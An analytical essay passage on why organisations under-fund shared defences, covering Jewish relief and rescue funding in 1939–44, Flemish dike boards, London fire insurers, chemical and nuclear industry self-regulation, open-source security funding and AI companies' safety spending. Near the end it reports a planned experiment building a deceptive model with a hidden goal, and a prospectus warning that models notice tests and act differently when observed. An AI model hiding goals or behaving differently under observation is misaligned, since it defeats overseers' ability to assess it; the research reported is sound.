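Overseas relief bore most of the decline. Its allocation fell by 36% between 1939 and 1941, while Palestine's fell by 17% and the refugee service's rose by 5%. There was a serious case for protecting the refugee service, because the authorities could deport immigrants who became dependent on public funds, and powerful groups wanted to stop immigration altogether. Ginzberg thought those groups would have succeeded if the newcomers had not found work and homes quickly. On that argument, relief paid in New York also kept immigration open to people still in Europe.

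The Zionists could argue that Palestine had recently taken in more Jewish immigrants than any other country, and that its economy needed new capital to absorb more. They also expected a future peace conference to respect Jewish claims in proportion to the strength of the Jewish economy in Palestine. The JDC's case rested on more immediate needs. People in Polish ghettos were dying, and communities stripped of their wealth could not feed the old, sick and young without outside help.

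Ginzberg found no common measure for comparing these claims. His own first priority was saving lives with food and medicine, and his second was helping people leave territory under Axis control. Palestine would have first claim on money for constructive work.

The merger barely changed the two main partners' relative shares. Over the three years, the Palestine appeal received on average 51% as much as the JDC, the same ratio as in the three years before the merger, when each raised its own money. Either partner could threaten to campaign alone, and during the negotiations for 1941 each thought it might do better that way. Fund-raising power seems to have influenced the division at least as much as any estimate of what the money would achieve.

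Free-riding explains some of the shortfall in the total. If American Jews all wanted Jews in Europe to survive, relief was a collective good for them, and each could leave others to pay for it. About 800 people gave half the money in the New York campaign of 1940, and about 6,500 gave 70% of it. Ginzberg estimated that 40,000 Jewish families had a combined income of $1 billion in 1940–41. The Appeal raised just over 1% of that amount, net, from donors of every income in 1941. Many wealthy people gave nothing, but some of them may not have cared about overseas relief, so the figures don't show how many were free-riding.

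New York is a clearer case. Refugees landed there and many stayed, but the city had no joint welfare fund and its Jewish agencies made no special allocation for them. Other communities set aside money for local refugees equal to 22% of what they gave to the Appeal. Ginzberg calculated that New York should have raised about $750,000 more a year. It could avoid this because the national Appeal paid for the refugee service.

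The mission view fits the welfare funds in other cities better. These funds supplied about two-thirds of the Appeal's net income. Ginzberg thought their collections had grown largely because donors were worried about Jews overseas. Yet many funds were keeping more of the money for local purposes. He complained of a widespread tendency to provide amply for every local need before releasing money for refugees and overseas relief, a clear case of residual funding.

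Some people excused low giving by saying that wartime restrictions left the overseas organisations unable to use more money. Ginzberg rejected this, and although he was writing partly to encourage donations, he had good evidence. The JDC had found a way to help Jews in Germany without sending dollars there. Emigrants gave marks to a Jewish relief organisation in Germany, which spent them on people who remained, and the JDC paid for the emigrants' passage with dollars outside the country. Each dollar spent on passage also provided an average of 30 marks for relief at first, and eight by 1941, when German Jews were much poorer.

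In Shanghai, which had admitted Jews when other places would not, about 22,000 refugees were receiving an average of four cents each a day. Doubling that would have cost about $320,000 a year, less than 3% of the Appeal's total for 1941. The extra money would clearly have done a lot of good, so this is strong evidence of under-investment.

Extra money was less certain to help people leave German territory. Between June 1940 and September 1941 the JDC's emigration bureau, which handled cases where relatives or friends could help with the fare, spent about $1.8 million and helped more than 9,000 people leave Europe. But it also had more than 9,000 cases, most involving several people, where the money was available but exit permits or entry visas were missing. In 1941 the Germans stopped issuing exit permits to Jews of working age. More money could improve ships or reassure a country that refugees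 would not need public support, but it could not secure visas from governments determined to refuse them.

### Rescue from Palestine, 1942 to 1944

The leaders of the Yishuv, the Jewish community in Palestine, faced the same obstacles, and their mission was harder to set aside. Their main body, the Jewish Agency, worked under British rule to build the Jewish national home. Much of its money came through the Keren Hayesod fund, whose donors expected their money to pay for settlement, schools and immigration. In the year to September 1941, the Zionist agencies in Palestine spent about $8.25 million, including almost $2.4 million to repay loans, $1.5 million on land and $1.4 million on new farms. They spent $670,000 on children who had come from Germany, Austria and Czechoslovakia without their parents.

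On 23 November 1942 the Agency's executive announced that the Germans were systematically annihilating Europe's Jews. The executive left rescue largely to a small committee that already dealt with Polish Jews and whose members kept their other jobs. The committee's leading figure was Yitzhak Gruenbaum, formerly a prominent politician in Poland.

Some Zionists thought this arrangement was a disgrace. At a meeting on 18 January 1943, whose minutes appear in Jewish Virtual Library's *Zionist General Council Discusses Plight of European Jewry*, Moshe Kolodny demanded a department that worked only on rescue. Melech Neustadt complained that committee members were too busy to give rescue more than fifteen minutes each. Yehoshua Sofersky said they met once a week or every other week, although there might be only three or four months left to save Jews in the Balkans. He wanted members to drop all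 their other duties for those months or make way for people who would.

In the same debate, Gruenbaum opposed using Keren Hayesod money for rescue. He gave Zionist work priority and feared that the demands for rescue would push it into second place. He wanted it to keep its own income, with rescue funded by what people gave in addition. He was not opposed to rescue itself, although hostile writers often present his position that way. JTA's *Allies Charged with Failure to Fulfill Promises to Rescue Jews of Europe* lists him among the leaders who appealed to the public for the Rescue Fund.

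The Yishuv did try to raise such money. Later in 1943 its elected assembly announced a campaign to raise $1 million in a month, according to JTA's *Palestine Proclaims Million Dollar Drive to Save Jews from Nazi Europe*. The labour federation promised $200,000 of it. The campaign was the largest that Jews in Palestine had announced for relief abroad, and its target equalled about 12% of what the Zionist agencies had spent in 1940–41. In JTA's *Zionist War Time Congress Discusses Post War Possibilities for Palestine*, the Agency's treasurer, Eliezer Kaplan, put the income of the Agency and Keren Hayesod at more than $10 million over about three years, with 30% going to agricultural settlement. None of these figures is a total for rescue spending, because the $1 million was only a target and the Agency could also pay for rescue from loans and other parts of its budget.

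Rescue also partly served the Zionist mission. Moshe Shertok, who ran the Agency's political department, told the assembly that no sacrifice was too great and that Zionist work would suffer without the newcomers. In *Revisionist Criticism of the Yishuv Leadership During the Holocaust*, Weitz found that the Agency's leaders and their right-wing Revisionist critics both tied rescue to admission to Palestine and rejected plans to settle Jews elsewhere, even though the critics accused the leaders of exploiting the genocide to raise funds and keep power.

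In May 1944 the leaders had to consider a proposal that excluded Palestine as a destination. Joel Brand, a member of a Jewish rescue group in Budapest, reached Istanbul with an offer from Adolf Eichmann, who was organising the deportation of Hungary's Jews. According to the minutes in Jewish Virtual Library's *Zionists Debate Rescue of Hungarian Jews*, the Germans would release 100 Jews for each truck, and wanted 10,000 trucks for use on the eastern front, along with coffee, tea, cocoa and soap. The Jews would have to go to Spain or Portugal. Deportations of 12,000 people a day were expected to begin the following week.

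Gruenbaum called the offer a satanic provocation and expected nothing from it, but he wanted to keep the talks going to gain time. Shertok replied that the aim had to be rescue, and David Ben-Gurion, the chairman, said they should cling to a hope of one in a million. The executive agreed to send Shertok to Turkey. It also voted to inform the British, although Gruenbaum objected that the plan would fail once the Allies knew. Ben-Gurion thought they could not move without government help. If the leaders had cared only about immigrants for Palestine, they would have had little reason to pursue a plan that sent everyone elsewhere.

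The Agency had no trucks and could not have sent them through Allied lines. A Hungarian intermediary had also heard a price of $500 a person. At that price, the $10 million that the Agency and Keren Hayesod had received over three years would have paid for 20,000 people, fewer than were expected to be deported in two days. Britain and the United States also restricted payments to enemy territory and would not supply the trucks, and the British detained Brand. By early July the Germans and their Hungarian helpers had deported more than 400,000 Jews.

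Historians disagree about how much blame this leaves for the Agency. The best-known critic is the Israeli writer Tom Segev, author of *The Seventh Million* (1991). Polisar's *Making History* summarises his charge as errors of omission and commission towards the victims and survivors. The harshest form of the mission view is that the leaders looked down on Jews in the diaspora and cared above all about building a state. *Was the Yishuv Indifferent to the Holocaust?* (Amos, 2010), a blog post that disputes this accusation, attributes it to critics in Segev's tradition.

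Porat (1990), in *The Blue and the Yellow Stars of David*, dates the turning point in the leaders' understanding of the killing to the end of 1942, which suggests their earlier inaction was partly a failure to understand. She is more critical of their priorities than Friling (2005), but also stresses how little power they had. Friling describes a wide range of rescue attempts and rejects the idea that Ben-Gurion and the Yishuv ignored Europe's Jews. According to the Jewish Book Council's review of his book, *Arrows in the Dark*, one of its three parts covers the financing of rescue, including the efforts of Ben-Gurion and Kaplan. If those efforts took place outside Gruenbaum's committee, the committee's fifteen minutes are a poor measure of what the leadership did.

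*The West, the Yishuv, and the rescue debate regarding Slovakia and Hungary* (2008) puts more weight on forces outside the Yishuv's control. It reassesses four disputed cases in those two countries and concludes that the powers and interests involved made the chances of large-scale rescue "totally unreal".

Given these constraints, even the whole settlement budget probably could not have saved hundreds of thousands of people. The constraints are a weaker reason for refusing to move any of it, because smaller efforts, such as feeding people in hiding or getting a few hundred across a border, could still save lives. The committee's part-time work is the hardest to excuse, because its members could have handed their other duties to colleagues for three months with almost no loss and without asking London or Washington. Neustadt admitted that they might not save many people even then, but he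 thought that nobody could yet claim to have done everything possible.

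## Whether joint bodies and compulsory payment raise spending

If organisations under-invest because each leaves the cost to others, changing how they pay should raise spending, even when the danger and their missions stay the same. Landowners, insurers, chemical firms, nuclear power companies and software users have changed how they pay for a shared defence. The law now requires some of them to pay, while others have set up a joint body, which several organisations fund to defend them all.

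### Dikes in coastal Flanders

Until the 13th century, landowners on the Flemish coast each maintained particular dikes, waterways and sluices themselves. Local magistrates checked the work and punished neglect. A dike protects the land only as well as its weakest section, so each landowner already had some reason to match his neighbours' efforts, and the risk of punishment gave him a further reason.

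The historian Soens, in *Explaining deficiencies of water management in the late medieval Flemish coastal plain*, describes how separate organisations began to take over water management from the 1230s. By the 1270s people called them *wateringen*, or water boards. They charged all landowners a uniform land tax and hired labourers or contractors. The tax was hard to avoid because, under the count of Flanders' "right of abandon", an owner who could not or would not pay for dike works could lose the land.

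The record of this system suggests that free-riding was not the main problem. Everyone contributed, and a board could send money to the weakest stretch of dike, which a farmer tending his own stretch had no reason to do. Yet at least sixteen severe storm surges flooded the coast of the southern Low Countries between 1280 and 1570, about one every eighteen years. Zeeland Flanders, now the southernmost strip of the Dutch coast, lost 45 parishes. In the 17th century only one surge was catastrophic. Soens cites research that rules out changes in sea level and storminess as the main causes.

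Soens (2011), in *Floods and money*, finds that investment in water control also declined overall as the region's small peasant farms went into crisis in the 14th century, while storm surges disrupted it only briefly. The board at Blankenberge, near Bruges, employed unskilled labourers for an average of 7,386 days a year in nine sample years between 1285 and 1408, but only 1,476 in nine sample years between 1478 and 1569. These figures exaggerate the fall in spending, because the boards were giving more of the work to contractors.

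The accounts begin in the 1280s, when the boards were already collecting taxes, so they can't show what farmers' own labour had been worth before. They show that spending could fall for a long time under compulsory payment, but not whether it rose when taxes first replaced labour. Landowners already had to contribute under the older system, so the reform did more to change the form of their contribution than to introduce compulsion.

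Soens attributes much of the decline to changes in land ownership. The tax was due in cash within two or three weeks, which was hard on smallholders, who had plenty of labour but little money. In the Oude Yevene, a board in Zeeland Flanders, it cost the equivalent of more than 200 litres of wheat per hectare in one year out of three between 1383 and 1410. Peat digging had also lowered the ground and used up a source of extra income. Many smallholders gave up their land, and abbeys, townspeople and a few wealthy villagers acquired it. The Oude Yevene had 41 landowners per hundred hectares in 1388 and 14 in 1550. By then, 28 owners held 45% of the land and supplied almost half of the board's budget.

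These large owners mostly lived elsewhere, let their land on short leases, and wanted low taxes. In January 1565 ice and a storm damaged the Gaternisse board's dikes. The board's managers quickly repaired them and raised some. The largest landowners thought the work unnecessary and far too expensive, and in 1566 they forbade even emergency repairs without their approval. At Blankenberge, the general assembly of landowners often met four to seven times a year in the 14th century. By the 16th century it rarely met more than once a year, and the managers consulted the principal owners instead.

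Each owner paid for the dikes in proportion to the land he held, much as NATO's members paid fixed percentages for their shared facilities, so he could not gain by leaving the cost to others. Owners could still neglect dikes that protected their own land, because they were not the only people at risk. In the earlier worked example, the best total for five equal members was 500. Suppose the five are landowners who split the cost equally, and that their tenants and labourers together gain as much again, because floods also destroy homes and livestock. The best total for everyone is now 1,000, but a board that answers only to the owners will stop at 500. The polder (low land enclosed by dikes) then gets half the defence it should have, even though nobody on the board is free-riding.

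An absentee owner could also abandon a dangerous place more easily than a farmer who lived there. By 1553 most religious institutions had given up their land in the Oude Land polder on the island of Kadzand. Soens describes a vicious spiral in such places, in which high dike costs led owners to spend as little as possible, which made flooding more likely.

Some of this land may not have been worth defending. At Blankenberge, water control never took more than 10% of rental income. In the more exposed Oude Yevene, it took 20% to 30% in normal years and 40% or more in bad periods, so owners paid more where the danger was greater. But abandonment was not always a last resort. The abbey of Our Lady of the Dunes tried to avoid paying for dikes on some estates in eastern Zeeland Flanders, and the only available account of its property there, from 1560, shows a net profit of 54.8%.

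The tax at Blankenberge became steadier as well as lower. Its coefficient of variation, which measures how far yearly amounts typically differ from the average, fell from 84% in 1280–1350 to 40% in 1531–1580. Steady funding is good for routine maintenance, but it could also mean that owners refused to pay more when the dikes needed it. Borrowing may also have kept the tax steady, because it let the board spread the cost of a disaster over several years. Interest on the board's loans of 1570 came to no more than 71 pounds a year, when its ordinary income had averaged 944.

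The lost parishes are a weaker measure of under-investment than the accounts, because flooding had other causes too. War and revolt interrupted maintenance, peat digging made the land easier to flood, and the counts of Flanders let people overuse the dunes that protected the coast. Soens accepts that these mattered, but thinks changes in property and power mattered more in the long run. In a later book, *De spade in de dijk*, he links the same change in ownership to less inclusive management, lower investment and a higher risk of floods.

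Holland kept inspection separate from payment for longer. Large regional boards existed there before 1200, but until the 15th or even the 16th century they mainly judged disputes and inspected the works, while villages did the maintenance and divided it among farms. Many districts then moved to common funding, and large landowners gained formal control over budgets there too. Costs could still be divided unfairly under common funding. Van Cruyningen (2017), in *Sharing the Cost of Dike Maintenance in the South-Western Netherlands*, a study of polders in trouble between 1715 and 1795, describes powerful groups using the institutions of the time to shift costs onto poorer groups.

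Floods alone did not correct this. *Economic inequality and institutional adaptation in response to flood hazards* (Van Bavel, Curtis and Soens, 2018) found that communities tended to reform their institutions only when the danger directly affected the interests of people with wealth and power. The modern Dutch calculations described earlier, which found that many coastal standards were already high, include the losses of everyone behind the dike, whether or not they own land.

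### London's insurers and the people who paid nothing

Fire insurers in London began employing their own firefighters because putting out a fire cost less than paying to rebuild a house. They fixed metal plates to buildings so that brigades could tell who insured them. According to Read (2016), insurers often agreed to reimburse a rival whose brigade saved one of their clients. This addressed free-riding among insurers, but when a house was uninsured there was no insurer to reimburse the brigade.

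The cost of running so many brigades rose as the number of insurers grew. Ten insurers merged their brigades into the London Fire Engine Establishment on 1 January 1833, and others joined over the next few years, according to London Fire Brigade's *Early insurance brigades*. A magazine article from about 1865, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, describes an earlier, smaller partnership. Only the Sun, the Union and the Royal Exchange supported it wholeheartedly at first. The Atlas and the Phœnix then joined, but the rest held back until 1833. Any insurer could join the new Establishment if it paid its share of the expenses.

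The insurers merged their brigades partly to spend less. If two brigades used to race to the same fire, one could do the work for less money, so a fall in spending would not have shown that the joint body had failed. The better test is how much protection London got and how much more would have been worth paying for.

Insurers shared the cost of the brigade, but owners without insurance did not contribute. The brigade protected their buildings too, presumably in part because a fire there could spread to an insured warehouse next door. Suppose insurers bear £1 of every £3 that fires destroy. They would enlarge the brigade until the last pound spent saved £1 of insured property, but that pound would save £3 of property in all. London would therefore have too few firefighters even if every insurer paid its full share.

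In 1861 a fire at Cotton's Wharf on Tooley Street took two weeks to extinguish and caused millions of pounds of damage, according to London Fire Brigade's *Metropolitan Fire Brigade*. It also killed James Braidwood, the Establishment's superintendent. *The original firefighters*, by the modern insurer Zurich, describes it as the first time most fire insurers had lost money since they began running brigades. The insurers raised their premiums and made owners of warehouses and wharves store goods more safely. Both steps reduced the insurers' losses without enlarging the brigade.

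The next year the insurers told the Home Secretary that they could no longer be responsible for London's fire safety, because they had often put out fires for free. Their threat to stop paying was more credible than a large NATO ally's would have been. They could charge more or refuse to insure a dangerous wharf, but the government would have had no proper fire brigade for the capital.

Parliament passed the Metropolitan Fire Brigade Act in 1865, and a public brigade took over on 1 January 1866. Under the Act, insurers still had to pay £35 for every £1 million of property they insured. Local ratepayers, including owners without insurance, now had to contribute up to a halfpenny in the pound, and the government added £10,000 a year.

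London Fire Brigade's *The Tooley Street fire* describes the old Establishment as efficient but much too small for a growing city. The free-riding view would predict this, though a public fire service has an obvious interest in this account of its own origins. The new brigade expanded over the following decades, but London grew too, and some of the brigade's expansion would probably have been necessary whoever paid.

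The insurers' complaint is more specific evidence, because they identified people who benefited without paying. But they also hoped to move a cost onto the public, and they had put up with the arrangement for almost thirty years. They seem to have tolerated a shared brigade that ignored the losses of the uninsured until a single fire wiped out their profits.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

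Chemical companies share a reputation, so one bad accident can hurt them all. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most did not distinguish between companies. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) argues that when an industry fails to control itself, the harm often falls on the whole industry rather than on the firm responsible.

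The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. It required all members to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than a hundred management practices. The codes listed practices without setting targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

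King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. It covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned roughly a third of the plants because they were large.

For each plant, King and Lenox added up the reported emissions of 246 toxic chemicals, weighting each chemical by the inverse of the accidental spill size, in pounds, that triggers a legal duty to act. One pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then compared the plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same narrow line of business that year, so that a firm did not score badly merely because it was big or made something that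 is always dirty to produce. A firm's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

The firms that joined were typically larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. The theory of collective goods predicts this, since such firms have the most to lose from a bad reputation. But members also polluted more than average for their size and line of business. They may have joined to learn from cleaner companies, or because membership made them hard to tell apart from those companies, which King and Lenox call a smoke screen.

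When King and Lenox allowed for size, earlier pollution and other measured differences, members improved relative to their sectors more slowly than non-members. When they also allowed for lasting differences between firms that they could not measure, members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The second test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, which makes an effect hard to detect. Together, the results are good evidence against a large benefit from membership and weaker evidence that membership did harm.

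The industry as a whole did much better, cutting its total emissions, weighted by toxicity, by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined.

New laws are another possible explanation. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out in *Management-Based Strategies* that the association was drawing up Responsible Care around the time Congress was debating changes to the Clean Air Act. Companies expecting stricter rules would have had reason to clean up whether or not they belonged to the association.

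The study has other limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. They may also have improved in areas that King and Lenox did not measure, such as emergency planning or the safe transport of chemicals. Pollution is also an imperfect measure of spending, because a company could have hired more safety staff and still released as much as before. But if members did spend more, the spending brought no visible improvement in the kind of pollution that had long worried the public most.

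King and Lenox offer a persuasive reason for this. Apart from any legal penalties, a company's pollution harmed other members mainly by damaging the industry's reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing people's opinions instead of cutting pollution. A water board can't do the same, because public opinion doesn't affect whether a dike holds. Nash similarly found that trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. For those industries, looking safer was a large part of the collective good.

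### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

American nuclear companies were in a similar position after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in March 1979. Another serious accident anywhere could have led the government to close reactors everywhere. By the end of that year the companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They fund it jointly, and every company that operates a commercial reactor in the country is a member.

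INPO grades each plant after a visit by a team that includes experienced staff who run similar reactors at other companies. Managers therefore can't simply declare that they have followed a code, as chemical companies could. The chief executive then has to hear the grade in front of other companies' chief executives. A bad grade can also raise insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's assessments into account when it sets them.

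The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives these grades more force. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which can then inspect the plant itself, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whom they cite, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that INPO could call on when a company would not listen. He judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

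It is difficult to say how much of this success came from inspection. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Every company belonged to INPO, so nobody could compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The industry was also smaller than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between its companies, so a firm that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that spent less.

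Safety also earned the companies money. A reactor that breaks down less often sells more electricity, and American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 but almost 90% in 2000. Better maintenance was a joint product, with a private return as well as a shared one. A chemical company may save some material by releasing less of it, but for many pollutants this saving is much smaller. INPO might have found it harder to persuade nuclear companies to spend on safety if a better reputation had been their only gain.

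### Open-source software after Heartbleed

Users of OpenSSL, the free encryption software described earlier, did not have to pay for it, and few did. About two weeks after the Heartbleed flaw became public in April 2014, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced a joint fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Around a dozen technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years. A single $100,000 pledge was fifty times the roughly $2,000 OpenSSL had been receiving in donations each year. The fund soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code.

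The companies had as much reason to free-ride after Heartbleed as before it, because they could still use OpenSSL without paying and nobody could punish them for it. Free-riding alone therefore cannot explain why they had given so little until then. The flaw made the companies pay attention to software they had used for years, which fits the mission view. It also taught them that a widely trusted program could be in poor condition, so their payments could also have been a reasonable response to news of a greater danger. Either way, $100,000 was so little for companies of this size that they hardly needed to worry about others not paying.

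A later flaw led to a similar surge in funding. In December 2021, researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, another widely used program. The Open Source Security Foundation, which had taken over from the first fund in 2020, then proposed a two-year plan costing about $150 million. By May 2022, companies had pledged about $30 million. The foundation had reason to aim high, so the gap doesn't prove that companies should have paid the full amount.

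In September 2025 the foundation and several organisations that distribute open-source software complained in a joint statement that a few donors paid most of the cost while most large commercial users contributed nothing. The statement came more than a decade after Heartbleed, so the voluntary funds had evidently not ended free-riding. They had mainly persuaded some very large companies to pay for part of the work.

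AI companies are now among those donors. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. At $200,000 a person, that would employ about 60 programmers for a year to help with many thousands of projects. AI models can find flaws quickly, but they have made it easy to send volunteers more reports than they can check, so the donors are partly paying for work their own products create.

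In April 2026 Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in credits for using its Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. Some of the $4 million may already be counted in the $12.5 million. The credits may be useful, but a project that needs someone to fix the flaws the model finds would benefit more from the same amount in cash. The credits also introduce people to a product Anthropic sells.

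### Compulsion, inspection, sanctions and shocks

| Arrangement | Was payment compulsory? | Who checked? | Penalty for neglect | Recent shock | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish water boards | Yes | Members of the board | Loss of land | None that explains the change | Investment fell over the long run |
| London's public fire brigade | Yes | Public authorities | Legal action for unpaid rates | Tooley Street fire | More people paid, and the brigade grew |
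| INPO | In practice | Staff from other plants | Higher premiums, action by the regulator | Three Mile Island | Probably safer plants |
| Responsible Care | No | Each company itself | Expulsion, never used in the first decade | Bhopal and falling public trust | Members improved no faster |
| Core Infrastructure Initiative | No | The fund, for work it paid for | None | Heartbleed | A large rise from almost nothing |

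Shocks seem to determine when organisations act much more than how well they act. INPO and Responsible Care each followed a shock, but only INPO has a good claim to have made its members safer. The money that follows a shock can be useful even if it does not last, as when it paid for two new developers at OpenSSL. But on the Flemish coast, investment declined even though a severe surge struck roughly once in a generation.

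Compulsory payment made the most difference where the people who benefited had no other reason to pay. Owners of uninsured buildings in London would not have joined an insurers' club, so only a tax could make them pay. In Flanders, compulsion brought in the money, but the largest landowners still decided how much to collect. Compulsory payment can therefore widen the group that pays, as the free-riding view holds, but it raises spending to the best level only if the people who set the amount consider everyone's losses.

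Someone has to check compliance when members can fake it. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need explicit penalties, applied by "informed outsiders" who know enough to judge a company's performance and have no stake in the result. INPO and Responsible Care fit this suggestion, but their industries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it. INPO's inspectors also come from the industry, so they are outsiders only to the plant they visit. The regulator behind them makes it harder for companies to agree to go easy on one another.

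The Flemish boards also had inspectors, called *dijkschepenen*, who examined the works, settled disputes and authorised the tax. At Moerkerke, near Bruges, a wealthy villager named Jan van Wulpen served at least fourteen terms as the board's treasurer between 1483 and 1506. During the same years he was also one of its managers and one of its inspectors.

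## Where safety ranks in AI companies' spending

Most of the organisations in the earlier cases existed for something other than defence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both say they want AI to benefit humanity. That purpose seems to include defence, since they could hardly achieve it if AI caused a catastrophe. If safety is part of their core mission, having a different mission cannot easily explain why they would spend little on it.

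### Whether safety is already the mission

Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 to build AI that would "benefit humanity", partly because they thought Google's purchase of DeepMind had given one company dangerous control, according to a Bloomberg columnist in Mint. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 as a more "safety-focused" company. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus for investors ahead of a share sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses in it of the term "Company Purpose", which means developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit. Anthropic also says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve this.

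Benefiting humanity is a broader aim than safety. A model that helps discover a drug also benefits people, so an executive who moves computers from safety research to the next model can honestly say she is still serving the company's purpose. She can't tell from that purpose alone which of the two should come first.

Funders are likely to judge Anthropic mainly by its revenue, which was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. In a September draft of its prospectus, the company told investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It also described continuous, overlapping releases as an inherent part of keeping its models among the most capable.

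Outside investors will have little power to make Anthropic put revenue ahead of safety, however. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders collectively control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. They could choose to put safety first, although the company would still have to pay for its computers.

Amodei thinks AI companies rarely have to choose between safety and profit. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. If so, the same work would produce both safety and profit, as maintenance did at American nuclear plants. This is plausible for faults that customers notice. A firm will pay more for a coding assistant that follows instructions, but it has much less reason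 to pay for research into whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon.

These companies only partly fit the description of organisations with another core mission. Their stated purpose includes safety, but most of their income comes from selling their models' capabilities.

### Whether building stronger models is itself a defence

The companies also argue that capability research, the work that makes models more powerful, is necessary for safety. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) gives an example from Anthropic, where the researcher Evan Hubinger wanted to build a deceptive version of Claude. It would have one goal that users knew about and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then test whether standard training, in which human ratings steer a model's behaviour, removed the deception.

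Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned Hubinger not to assume that the deception would survive, because simple deception might disappear in training merely for being inefficient. Hubinger replied that if it did, he might not have tried hard enough to produce it. A weak model might be too clumsy to deceive anyone, so an experiment on it would reveal little about a strong one. Theory and old models are poor substitutes for a new model in this kind of research.

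Critics answer that Anthropic creates much of the danger it studies. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said that Anthropic wanted investors' money for a race towards more autonomous systems, even though it admitted that safety might fall behind. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* calls it a paradox that Anthropic says it must build more powerful AI to make AI safer, when more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously.

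Anthropic supported the critics' case when it warned in the draft prospectus that models may be aware of its tests, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. More capable models increasingly recognise when they are being observed and change their behaviour. A stronger model therefore gives safety researchers something new to study but can also make their results less reliable.

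The experiment on deception shows that safety researchers need access to strong models. It doesn't show how fast a company should build them, or that each company has to build its own. In an invented example, a company has 100 units of computing power and gives 6 to safety research, each of which produces one unit of protection. If each of the other 94 units produced 0.1 units of protection as a by-product, capability research would add 9.4 units, more than the safety team's 6. But if each of those 94 also added 0.15 units of danger, capability research would add 14.1 units of danger and leave everyone 4.7 units worse off before counting the safety team's work. Nobody can measure protection and danger this precisely, but anyone who counts the protection from capability research also has to subtract the danger it adds.

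### What Anthropic tells investors about dividing its money

In the draft prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns were unclear. It told investors it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety. It gave no figure for safety spending, Hindustan Times reports. Investors therefore could not tell from the draft how much of the money goes to safety.

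Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to thezvi, so its funds are hard to describe as limited. It had also promised much of its future money to suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes agreements that include paying Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029.

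Long contracts can make defence the easiest thing to cut in a bad year. That would be a danger for safety salaries and grants to outside researchers, but less so for computing power. The contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for computers, but presumably not to use them for capability research, so managers could give more of them to safety researchers without spending more. The company would give up the work another team would have done with them.

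Thezvi thinks Anthropic's public prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thinks Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus is some evidence of where safety ranks for Anthropic, because it told potential investors what the company planned to do. But a company selling shares has reason to sound like a good investment and to avoid promises that shareholders could later sue over.

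The same caution applies to the number of pages Anthropic gave to risks. Risks took up about 80 of the draft's 261 main pages, compared with about 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. A long list of warnings protects a company against lawsuits even if it spends nothing to reduce the risks.

### Six per cent of which computing power

Anthropic has published one figure for the share of its resources that goes to safety work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), it reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists the work that counted as safety, including alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), interpretability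 (working out what happens inside them) and evaluations.

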